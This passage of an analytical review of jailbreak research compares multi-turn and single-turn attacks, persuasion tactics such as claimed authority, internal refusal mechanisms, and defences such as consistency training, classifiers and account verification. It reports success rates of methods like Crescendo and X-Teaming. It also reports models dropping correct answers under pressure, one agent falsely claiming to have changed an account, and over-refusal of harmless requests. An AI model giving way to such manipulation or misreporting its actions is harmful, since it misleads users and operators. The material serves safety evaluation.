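Conley and Chang don't explain why the Nova models had lower rates. One likely reason is that the two tests used different attacks. The single-turn prompts used templates such as impersonation and paraphrase, and Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates. If the Nova models are unusually weak against those templates, their single-turn rates would be high however they behaved in conversation. Conley and Chang also don't establish that the requests were the same in both tests. The fall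 of 34.74 points for Nova Lite and the rise of 55.25 points for Gemini 3 Pro may therefore reflect a change of attack or request more than the effect of a conversation.

Conversation can also make a model more cautious. Jordan's experiment is better evidence for this because it used the same final request in every condition. Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance by an average of 17.8 points across the nine models. The largest drop was 34.5 points, on GPT-5 mini.

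After refusing a large request on an unrelated topic, five models became significantly less compliant, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, but Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 became more compliant, by 16.8 and 10.7 points. Jordan suggests that, for these two, refusing something extreme may make a modest request look reasonable. All these figures come from Jordan's mild opinion questions, so they may not apply to more dangerous requests.

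Jordan also cites two findings on harmful requests. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025), attacks succeeded in 6.6% of conversations that opened with a refusal, compared with 54.7% overall. Much of that gap could arise because the requests a model refuses at the start are the ones it is most likely to keep refusing. But in a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues, placing example refusals in the conversation reduced attack success, which suggests that refusals in the context also help the model resist.

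### Strategies and the reasoning setting

Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategy families. Average success rates across the models ranged only from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. Within each family, however, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points. They take this as evidence that testers should publish results by strategy.

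The spread within families is weak support for that advice. The models' overall multi-turn rates range from 7.89% to 88.30%, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off scored high on all five strategies. Gaps of about 80 points would therefore appear within every family even if each model were equally vulnerable to all five. Models that resist one strategy but give in to another are stronger support. Conley and Chang report material variation of this kind, including in models with low overall rates.

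The topic of the request affected the average success rate more than the strategy did. Success rates ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, though these are based on only 54 and 75 attacks, respectively, across all the models.

The most convincing comparison in the study is between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, because they differ only in whether reasoning is on. Switching it on lowered the multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. A company that uses the model could therefore roughly halve its multi-turn failures in this test with that one change. Even with reasoning on, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn rate of the 15, and a result from one model doesn't show that reasoning helps others as much.

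### The same goals in one message and in a conversation

Guo and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used the same harmful goals in single-turn and multi-turn conditions, which makes their comparison easier to interpret than Cisco's. They used 132 harmful scenarios and divided each goal into a plan of about four steps. In the single-turn condition, they presented the whole goal in one message. In the multi-turn condition, a language model played the user and followed the plan, basing each message on the previous answers.

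| Model | Harm score, single-turn | Harm score, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

This agrees with the direction of Cisco's result for most models. GPT-5 mini looks perfectly safe in the single-turn condition, but its multi-turn score corresponds to 19 failures in 132 scenarios.

However, Guo and colleagues used only scenarios that divided naturally into at least three stages, which suit a conversation, and they rewrote more than half of the harmful ones in the full collection. The increase might be smaller for a goal that one short answer can satisfy. The single message also asked openly for the whole goal, while the conversation asked for parts of it, so the scores combine the effect of splitting the request with the effect of the context built up by earlier answers.

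### Does a longer conversation work better?

Conley and Chang support their case with a finding by Singhania and colleagues that models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one. This is a relative increase, from an implied average attack success rate of roughly 24% after the first turn to 40.93% after five, for six models tested in English.

Singhania and colleagues counted failures cumulatively, which makes some increase in the attack success rate almost certain over a longer conversation. An attack counts as successful at turn five if the model gave an unsafe answer at that turn or any earlier one, so the rate can't fall even if the model becomes more careful. The opening message accounted for about 24 points and the next four turns together for about 17, so each later turn added far fewer failures than the first. This doesn't show that the models grew more cautious, because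 the conversations that hadn't yet failed were probably the harder ones for the attacker.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, avoids that problem by allowing one attempt in each condition. It compares conversations of different lengths with single messages that pursue the same kinds of harmful goal. In the five categories where single messages succeeded least, six-turn conversations raised the attack success rate by up to 44.8%. But these categories had the most room for an increase because their single-turn rates were the lowest. The benchmark also groups conversations by the number of turns needed for a successful jailbreak, so the six-turn group contains only conversations already known to work. These figures show that some requests succeed only after several turns, but not how much an average request gains from each extra turn.

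Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found by contrast that adding turns usually made attacks less successful. They trained a small model by trial and error to write attacks in either one message or two. On Mistral 7B, both versions produced a forbidden answer about 65% of the time. On the other four target models, the single message did far better. The largest gap was on Qwen3 14B, where the single message succeeded 96.0% of the time and the two-message version 30.1%. In a separate test of whether attacks could make a model retract a correct answer, success fell as the attacker's turns increased from one to three.

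Huang and colleagues suspect that the attacking model had more difficulty learning to attack over longer conversations because it was hard to identify which message had led to a success. It may also have favoured direct approaches from the start. The result therefore reflects this attacker's limits as well as the targets' behaviour, but it does show that extra turns help only an attacker that can use them effectively.

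### Conversation or more attempts?

An attacker who sends five messages has five chances to succeed, whether or not the messages build on one another. To measure the effect of the conversation itself, a tester has to compare it with five separate single-message attempts.

Suppose a visitor sends the museum chatbot, which must not reveal the quiz answer, five messages in a single chat. The tester counts a failure if the answer appears at any point. The right control is five separate chats of one message each, counted as a failure if any of them produces the answer. If the single chat fails more often, the extra failures come from the conversation, not the number of attempts. The tester can then repeat the single chat with five messages written in advance. Any difference between the failure rates of the original and scripted chats shows how much the visitor gained by reacting to the chatbot's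 replies.

None of these studies makes the whole comparison, but several make part of it. Zhang and colleagues ran five published multi-turn attacks under two limits. The generous limit allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model. The strict one allowed 10, with no fresh starts and at most three retries per turn. These are the attack success rates on GPT-5:

| Attack method | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges |
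|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

Each method used its own judge, so the rows cannot be compared with one another. Within each row, the larger number of attempts accounted for about half of the success of Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, but none of Crescendo's. When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between the attacks, how an attack wrote its messages mattered most. The two strongest methods, Crescendo and X-Teaming, wrote each message after seeing the previous answers, which may explain their advantage.

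*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), which tests whether models follow rules set by a particular organisation, also suggests that adapting the attack matters. Five of the six models broke the rules about as rarely in simple multi-turn conversations as in response to single messages. For GPT-4o, the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%. When a program planned the attack and adapted it, GPT-4o's rate rose to 25.1%, and the highest rate among the six models was 84.4%. Some of that increase may again come from extra attempts, since a rule counted as broken if any of five strategies succeeded.

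Another way to isolate the effect of the conversation is to combine the user's messages into one. *M2S* (2025) does this with multi-turn jailbreaks. On many models, the single messages succeeded more often than the original conversations. For those attacks, the content of the user's messages was apparently enough without the model's earlier answers. But an attacker may still need a conversation to discover which content works, and the change in format could itself affect the result.

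*TurnWise* (2026) uses a similar control for ordinary tasks, comparing a model's answer in a conversation with its answer to an equivalent single message. Because both answers come from the same model, a difference between them can't come from one model being more capable than another. Safety testers could use the same method with harmful requests.

Even a well-controlled average may not apply to every tactic. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of agents that authorise payments, compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks by category. At the middle difficulty levels, single-turn attacks succeeded 10 times in 38,204 attempts and multi-turn attacks 130 times in 36,436, a rate nearly 14 times as high. But 112 of those 130 successes came from one category, forged receipts. Without that category, the multi-turn rate was only about twice the single-turn rate, and both were below 0.1%. Claims of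 authority succeeded 5 times in single messages and 13 times in conversations, out of more than 17,000 attempts each. Emotional manipulation never succeeded in either format.

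## Why social cues work on models, and what reduces their effect

Nobody yet knows why social cues work on language models. Researchers have proposed four explanations: models learn social habits from human text, preference training rewards agreeable answers, the goal of helping competes with the goal of refusing, and some context should change the answer. More than one may be true. The cause matters to developers because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

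### Habits learned from human text

Meincke and colleagues think the training text is an important part of the most plausible explanation for why social cues work on models. In that text, people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. A model that learns to continue the text also learns what usually follows each cue.

The cleanest test would use base models, which have had initial training but have not been trained to be helpful or to refuse requests. If a claim of authority did not change how a base model continued a conversation, human text alone could not explain the effect. Meincke and colleagues tested only finished models.

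In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The characters' activations differed mainly along one dimension, which they call the Assistant Axis. It runs from helpful professionals, close to the model's normal manner, to fantastical figures. When they shifted the activations of two base models towards the professional end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or kind. A chatbot's helpful character therefore seems to come partly from people in the training text. Its response to flattery or authority could come from there too, but Lu and colleagues did not test that.

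*IndicSafeEval* (2026), an evaluation of persuasion in Indian languages, reports that open models gave in more often in English and Hindi, in which they are fluent, than in some languages they handle poorly. It attributes many of the low rates to poor command of the language, since a model that barely understands a request can't give a harmful answer to it, whatever social cue accompanies it. The same pattern would also appear if models learned social cues along with each language.

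Differences between models are harder to explain this way. Companies train their models on broadly similar text, yet Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam found that authority was the strongest principle on two models and the weakest on a third. The rankings for Vicuna and Llama 2 were very similar, however, and Vicuna is a Llama model that other researchers trained further. Their shared initial training may explain the similarity, but with only one pair of models, it could be a coincidence.

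### Training that rewards agreeable answers

Preference training could strengthen these habits. Meincke and colleagues point out that the people who compare answers during this training reward the ones that feel polite, helpful and cooperative, so the model may also learn to give way to social pressure. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found more sycophancy in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

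If jailbreaks worked because models have a general tendency to please, the models that give in most easily on facts should also break rules most easily. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on seven models in *Correction or Manipulation?*. In about 23,000 conversations, a simulated user disputed the model's answer to an exam question, using plain disagreement, claimed expertise, repetition or a citation that the model could not look up. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned correct answers in 96% to 100% of conversations, depending on the tactic, compared with 4% when the user only asked it to double-check.

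Basta and colleagues then had the models act as customer-service agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only for verified users. Llama and four of the other models never broke the rule, so agreeing about an answer and breaking a rule seem to be separate weaknesses. However, this rule was explicit and easy to apply. Deciding whether a chemistry question is dangerous takes more judgement, so agreeableness could still matter there.

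The effect of stronger pressure also doesn't fit this explanation well. A model that gives way to please the user should do so more often when the user is more insistent. Human raters scored the force of each statement, and stronger statements reliably produced more concessions on only one of the seven models, Ministral 14B. They produced fewer on the two GPT-6 models. A direct test of this explanation would compare the same model before and after preference training, using the same persuasive messages and controls.

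### Helping against refusing

An older explanation is that developers train models towards two goals, safety and helpfulness, which can conflict. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that jailbreaks succeed partly because attackers exploit this conflict, wording a request so that refusing it would go against being helpful or following instructions. They also described inputs, such as ciphers, that the model could understand but that safety training had not covered. The survey *SoK* still attributes the success of persuasion and similar strategies to models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions, but this is an interpretation, not an experimental result.

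Competition between goals implies that the model complies despite representing the request as harmful. If it represents the request as harmless, the goals do not conflict. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by examining the model's activations.

### What changes inside the model

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded at the end of the user's request and again after the standard markers that follow it, just before the model begins its answer. The activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first point, and mainly by whether the model was about to refuse at the second.

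From these groups, Zhao and colleagues computed a direction for harmfulness, which is the difference between the average activations $\mu$ for harmful and harmless requests:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They computed a refusal direction in the same way from refused and accepted requests, using the activations just before the answer. To check that the two directions do different things, they gave the models harmless requests and asked whether each request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to produce refusing words without changing the assessment of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families.

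Zhao and colleagues then examined jailbreak prompts. Optimised text and templates usually lowered the refusal signal, but some of these prompts still registered as harmful. Some persuasive prompts registered as harmless. This counts against the goal-conflict explanation for at least some persuasive messages, because the model had registered no harm that the goal of being helpful could override.

The evidence is thin. The persuasive prompts were complete rewrites of the requests, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare them with similar rewrites without a persuasion technique. A model might register a rewrite as harmless because of the social cue, or because the rewrite has lost the words that usually signal harm. The models studied are also small and old, and only the developers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can record those models' activations. There may also be more than one mechanism.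 *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that different jailbreak strategies bypass refusal in different ways.

A similar change occurs over a conversation. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo, the method of gradual escalation, on Llama 3 8B and a version with extra safety training. They trained a small classifier on single exchanges to distinguish activations for harmful and harmless answers, and it was more than 99% accurate on new examples. They then took the final answer from each of five successful attacks and ran it through the model again with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. The classifier labelled less of the same answer harmful when more of the conversation was included.

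Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly identical results. Whether the model had written the earlier answers itself apparently made little difference, which weakens the idea that it was keeping to a commitment. But five conversations are a small sample, and Bullwinkel and colleagues analysed only successful attacks. A comparison with failed attacks would show whether the change in activations distinguishes the two.

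### Context that should change the answer

Some of the effect may be appropriate behavior. A request can be reasonable from one person and dangerous from another, so a useful model has to take context into account. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested 24 such requests, including one about getting into a locked phone, on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model. The model refused 62% without context, 33% when the user gave a legitimate reason and 71% when the user stated a harmful purpose.

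The model responded to context in the direction its developers would want, but a user who invented a legitimate reason would have had the same advantage as one who told the truth. The numbers are rough because, with 24 requests, the gap between 62% and 71% is only two refusals.

This explanation works only for cues that bear on whether the request is legitimate, as a user's profession may. Being someone's relative does not make a drug recipe safer, yet in the PNAS study by Meincke and colleagues, the unity cue raised compliance more than the authority cue did. If models responded only to relevant context, a family tie or an approaching deadline would have had no effect.

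### Training models to ignore the cue

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. Irpan and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model refused when they asked plainly but answered when they added a jailbreak. They trained the model to answer the jailbreak version with the same refusal it gave to the plain one. In a variant, they trained it to match its activations across the two versions instead of its words.

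These results are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests with jailbreaks, and XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
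| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Matching words | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Matching words stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests from WildJailbreak, up from 2%. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because these requests were chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues expect that also training on such harmless requests would reduce these refusals, but they did not try it.

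The results don't show how well the protection carries over to new tactics, because Irpan and colleagues report a single rate for a test that mixed jailbreaks seen in training with unseen ones. The training jailbreaks they describe are also mostly unlike social manipulation: role-play, text added before or after the request, and harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that protection against single-message attacks failed to carry over to multi-turn attacks. They tested a Llama model trained with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's activations when it begins to produce harmful text. In earlier work by other researchers, circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less than against the ordinary model. Some of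 the difference from the 3.8% rate comes from extra attempts, since the attacker had up to ten turns and could go back and try again up to ten times. The automated judge also sometimes counted attacks as successful when the researchers did not. Even so, a developer who had tested only single messages would have badly overestimated the model's protection.

Another limit of consistency training as a defense against social manipulation is that it teaches the model to ignore social cues. The model should ignore flattery or a deadline, but not a profession that gives the user a good reason to ask.

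### Reasoning and instructions to re-check

A model that reasons before it answers may recognise the tactic, and some do. Reasoning roughly halved the failures of Grok 4.1 Fast in conversation. But the PNAS effect appeared even with reasoning switched on, and Meincke and colleagues suggest that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. They did not run the same models with reasoning off, so their study can't show how much reasoning helped.

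Basta and colleagues tested a cheaper remedy, an instruction placed before the conversation. It told the model to re-check its answer when the user offered only their word, and to change it only if an argument or fact survived the re-check. Because the simulated user was sometimes right, they could measure the benefit and the cost together. If $H$ is how often a model gives way to a user who is right, and $F$ is how often it gives way to one who is wrong, its ability to tell the two apart is

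$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A model that gives way equally often to both scores 0, whether it always agrees or hardly ever does. Without the instruction, the two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models stayed below 0.9.

With the instruction, Llama gave way to wrong users who claimed authority in 11% of conversations, down from 97%. But it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. These rates give a score of about 0.9, well below those of the GPT-6 models. The instruction made GPT-6 Luna more resistant to every tactic, but the model also resisted correct users and became no better at telling them from wrong ones. Ministral 3B barely changed.

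Rejecting valid corrections is a failure similar to over-refusal. If the test had measured only how often users who were wrong persuaded the model, the instruction would have looked like a large improvement for Llama. Basta and colleagues did not test the instruction on harmful requests or on the customer-service agents.

### Classifiers and limits on activations

A developer can also add a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe so the product can block the unsafe ones. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, on prompts that had jailbroken their three models. They compared it with Latent Guard, which they built from each model's harmfulness activations.

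| Target model | Llama Guard 3, optimised text | Llama Guard 3, persuasion | Latent Guard, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 6.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 97.8% | 17.8% | 75.0% |

Llama Guard 3 detected nearly all the optimised text but very little of the persuasion. Its average over the two would be close to 50%, which describes neither result. Latent Guard did better, although Zhao and colleagues built it from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, without persuasive rewrites. Its protection therefore partly carried over to persuasion, but it still missed between 25% and 58% of the persuasive prompts, as one would expect if persuasion makes some requests register as harmless.

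Latent Guard's better detection did not bring more false alarms in the test. It correctly labelled 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, compared with 50% to 84.4% for Llama Guard 3. Newer commercial classifiers may detect much more persuasion, but OpenAI's published jailbreak rates can't show this because they exclude its production filters. *SoK* adds that such checks often require extra computation for each request and slow the product down.

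The amount of conversation a classifier receives may matter too. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the same answer registered as less harmful after a long conversation, which suggests checking the final exchange on its own. But a developer may also need to check the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful purpose over several messages that reveal it only when read together.

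Lu and colleagues tried intervening in the activations while the model writes. Their method, activation capping, stops the model from moving too far from its normal Assistant character:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations, $v$ is the Assistant Axis, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far along the axis the activations lie. The formula raises that value to $\tau$ if it is lower and otherwise changes nothing. On Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

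These jailbreaks told the model to adopt a harmful character, so the result may not extend to authority or flattery. It is more likely to extend to emotional appeals, because Lu and colleagues also found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users moved models away from the Assistant character even without a jailbreak attempt. They chose the settings that did best on these same tests, which probably makes the result look better than it is. Their four capability tests also do not measure over-refusal.

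### What a model cannot learn from text

Suppose that a nurse and an impostor send a chatbot exactly the same message $x$. The model has the same input in both cases, so its chance of complying must be the same:

$$P(\text{comply} \mid x, \text{nurse}) = P(\text{comply} \mid x, \text{impostor}).$$

Training, reasoning and classifiers can all raise or lower this probability, but none can make the two sides differ, because they all work from $x$.

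A text-only remedy can at most estimate how often such a claim is true. If 95 of every 100 people who send the message are nurses, a model that answers everyone helps five impostors, while one that refuses everyone fails 95 nurses. The developer has to choose between these errors based on how much harm each would do. Details in the message may help identify impostors for a while, since a real nurse might mention things that an impostor would not think of. They stop helping once impostors learn them or ask another language model to supply them.

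Models can also give too much weight to evidence they cannot check. In tests by Basta and colleagues, five of the seven models were more likely to give way when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. With citations, four models also became worse at telling whether the user was right. The citations could have helped a model that recognised the titles, because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

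Text-only remedies can still work well when it doesn't matter whether the user's claim is true. A model can ignore flattery, sincere or not, and it can refuse to help build a weapon of mass destruction even if the user is an expert. For less dangerous requests, it can sometimes give an answer that would help a real nurse and do little harm if the user is an impostor.

### Checking claims outside the conversation

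A service can check some claims by other means, such as sending a code to the customer's phone. In the customer-service test by Basta and colleagues, a system message told the agent whether the user had passed such a check. The simulated user then pressed for the change using claims of authority, social proof, citations or repetition.

Each model faced 960 conversations in which the verification was missing or invalid. Five of the seven never changed an account in these conversations, but did so in at least 98% of the conversations with valid verification. This protection was strong, caused almost no over-refusal, and required no training on the tactics. However, the simulated user followed a script, and for these models Basta and colleagues kept only scenarios that the agent handled correctly without pressure. An attacker who adapted to the agent's replies might have succeeded more often.

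The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B changed accounts without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those failures followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B did so in only 12 of 960, but it refused half of the verified requests and falsely reported making the change in another fifth.

The failures of Ministral 3B are a reason to check for a valid code in the account software as well as in the agent's instructions. If the software rejects any change without a valid code, talking the agent into attempting one won't change the account. Requests for information are much harder to protect this way, because the model's answer is itself the harmful result and only a filter can block it. A hospital could require staff to log in before using a medical chatbot, which would confirm that a user is a nurse but not what she intends to do with the answer. Most public chatbots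 have no comparable way to check a user's profession, and demanding proof would turn away people who have good reasons to ask but cannot or do not want to identify themselves.

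## What averaging does to a safety score

An aggregate score combines a model's failure rates on many requests, tactics or conditions into one number. In the PNAS study of persuasion, the average lift of 16 points included lifts of 7 points for flattery and 36 for a small first request. Averages make it easier to compare models and track them over time. But two models with the same average can have very different weaknesses, and changing the mix of tests can make the safer of two models look more dangerous.

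### The weights are choices

Suppose a tester measures a model's failure rate $f_{ij}$ for each tactic $i$ and topic $j$. The aggregate score $S$ is a weighted sum of these rates:

$$S = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, f_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of the score that comes from one combination of tactic and topic. A plain average over all $N$ prompts gives a combination with $n_{ij}$ prompts a weight of $n_{ij}/N$, so a tester who decides how many prompts to write about a topic also decides how much that topic counts.

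*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 398 HarmBench requests in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Of these, 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text and 56 concern chemical or biological harm, so copyright makes up 25% of the HarmBench score and chemical and biological harm 14%. A developer who worries mainly about weapons would want very different weights.

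No set of weights is neutral. A tester could weight each tactic by how often real attackers use it, which is hard to find out, or each topic by how much harm a failure would cause, which people disagree about.

Problems also arise when testers compare scores with different weights. Take two invented models, X and Y, tested on plain and persuasive requests:

| Model | Plain requests | Persuasive requests | Mix of 80% plain, 20% persuasive | Mix of 20% plain, 80% persuasive |
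|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 40% | 12% | 33% |
| Y | 6% | 45% | 13.8% | 37.2% |

X fails less often on both kinds of request, so it scores better whenever both models are tested on the same mix. But if X's developer reports the mostly persuasive mix and Y's developer the mostly plain one, X's published failure rate is 33% and Y's is 13.8%, so X looks more than twice as bad. This kind of reversal, called Simpson's paradox, can happen without any dishonesty, because X's developer may just have run a harder test.

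### Mean, worst case and tail

When two models take the same test, their order can depend on the weights only if each model does better on something. Here is another invented example. Model A fails 8% of the time on each of five tactics. Model B fails 1% of the time on four of them and 36% on the fifth. With equal weights, both average 8%:

$$\frac{5 \times 8\%}{5} = 8\%, \qquad \frac{4 \times 1\% + 36\%}{5} = 8\%.$$

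If the fifth tactic has weight $w$ and the other four share the rest, B's score is $1\% + 35\% \times w$, while A's stays at 8%. The scores are equal when $w$ is one fifth. A tester who gives the fifth tactic less weight than that will conclude that B is safer, and one who gives it more will conclude that A is.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five tactics | 8% | 8% |
| Mean of the worst two tactics | 8% | 18.5% |
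| Worst tactic | 8% | 36% |

The mean estimates how often attempts succeed if attackers use the tactics in the same proportions as in the test. This is useful to a company that wants to know how many bad answers to expect across all its users.

The worst case estimates how often an attacker succeeds after finding the model's weakest point. Against B, such an attacker succeeds 36% of the time instead of 8%. The worst case matters most when a single success could do serious harm, or when attackers share what works. An attacker who doesn't know the weak point and tries each tactic once would succeed about 34% of the time against A and 39% against B, assuming the attempts are independent. Most of B's disadvantage therefore depends on the attacker knowing its weak point.

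A tail measure averages only the worst results, such as the worst two tactics here or the worst tenth of a longer list. It estimates how badly a model does in its weak areas without relying on a single result.

The measured worst case is sensitive to chance. Suppose each of five tactics has an 8% chance of working on model A, and a tester tries each one 100 times. The measured rates will vary around 8%, and the highest will be about 11% on average, even though A is equally vulnerable to all five. With more tactics, the highest rate will tend to be higher still. The measured worst case can also be too low, because it covers only the tactics that the tester thought of.

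### Differences between topics

Published results show that compliance differs widely by topic, meaning what the user asks for. For *SocialHarmBench*, Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) wrote 585 requests on seven political topics and sent them to eight models without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that each of five models complied with, for five of the topics. The last column is the simple average across all seven topics.

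| Model | War crimes | Human rights violations | Surveillance | Propaganda | Historical revisionism | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.27% | 0.00% | 6.00% | 5.41% | 1.56% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.27% | 2.91% | 16.00% | 20.27% | 28.13% | 11.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.59% | 17.48% | 36.00% | 16.22% | 35.94% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.13% | 7.77% | 31.00% | 21.62% | 35.94% | 20.4% |
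| Mistral 7B | 30.38% | 28.16% | 36.00% | 59.46% | 62.50% | 44.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did equally well on requests about war crimes, but GPT-4o complied 18 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4 with requests for historical revisionism, such as essays that play down documented atrocities. GPT-4o's average compliance rate of 11.3% is far from its rate on either topic.

The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two real models, Qwen and Gemma. Qwen has the slightly lower average when every topic counts equally. When every request counts equally, Gemma's average is lower, at about 19.8% against Qwen's 20.2%, because Qwen does badly on human rights violations, the topic with the most requests. A leaderboard would still rank one model above the other, although the difference is far too small to matter to a user.

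The averages in the table differ from the "combined" rates that Pandey and colleagues publish. Those combined rates cannot be averages of the topics, because Mistral's is 27.71%, lower than its rate on any of the seven topics. The paper's abstract also reports rates of 97% to 98% for Mistral on some topics. These probably come from a separate test in which the researchers altered the models' weights to remove their safety training, since no rate for the unaltered model exceeds 62.5%.

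The models in that study are now old, but newer ones vary by topic too. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Nearly all of its 14 models scored above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity, but many scored below 0.10 on automated decision-making and on advice in heavily regulated industries. Some of those low scores may reflect disagreement about what a model should refuse, since many users would want a chatbot to answer questions about law or money. In an overall average, such an answer and a sexual deepfake count as the same kind of failure.

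GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect overall scores of 1.00. Their companies' filters had blocked every prompt before it reached the models, so these scores measure only the filters.

Averages can also hide opposite trends. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced a test that asks models to persuade people of various views and counts their attempts, whether or not they would convince anyone. In February 2026, the research group FAR.AI published a new round of the test in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people on clearly harmful topics, such as terrorism, and had improved on their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average for the three new models is about 30%, which is not close to the rate for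 any of them.

Gemini 3 Pro's rate depends heavily on its reasoning setting. With reasoning set to high instead of low, the rate was about 25%, below its predecessor's 35%. The wording of the instructions made less difference. When Kowal and colleagues removed a sentence that stated a research purpose and another that urged the model to try hard, the rate was still 75%.

Even the two improved models varied greatly by topic. They refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. The test also includes harmless topics, such as whether cake is better than pie, where a model should comply. An average over all topics would therefore mix failures with correct behaviour.

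None of these studies compares social tactics. A model that refuses to write extremist propaganda when asked openly may still write it for a user who claims to be a police trainer, even if its rate of harmful responses is low on every topic.

### When nearly every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models pass nearly all of it. Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four HELM Safety datasets about refusing harmful requests were saturated. On average, the 81 models on the leaderboard passed between 92% and 94% of the items in each of these three, compared with 67% in the fourth, HarmBench.

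Saturated tests shrink the differences between models' average scores. HELM Safety's overall score is the mean of five benchmarks, so a model that improves by 10 points on HarmBench alone gains only 2 points overall. If three of the five hardly vary between models, models with quite different HarmBench results can have similar overall scores.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, gives a way to measure how much a test item reveals. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. In their version, the information from item $j$ is

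$$I_j = a_j^2\, P_j\,(1 - P_j).$$

$P_j$ is the chance that a given model passes the item, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the item separates models of different ability. The product $P_j(1-P_j)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing. At a 93% chance it is 0.065, about a quarter as much, and at 99.9% it is 0.001. When models pass nearly every item, testers need a very large number of items or harder ones to tell good models apart.

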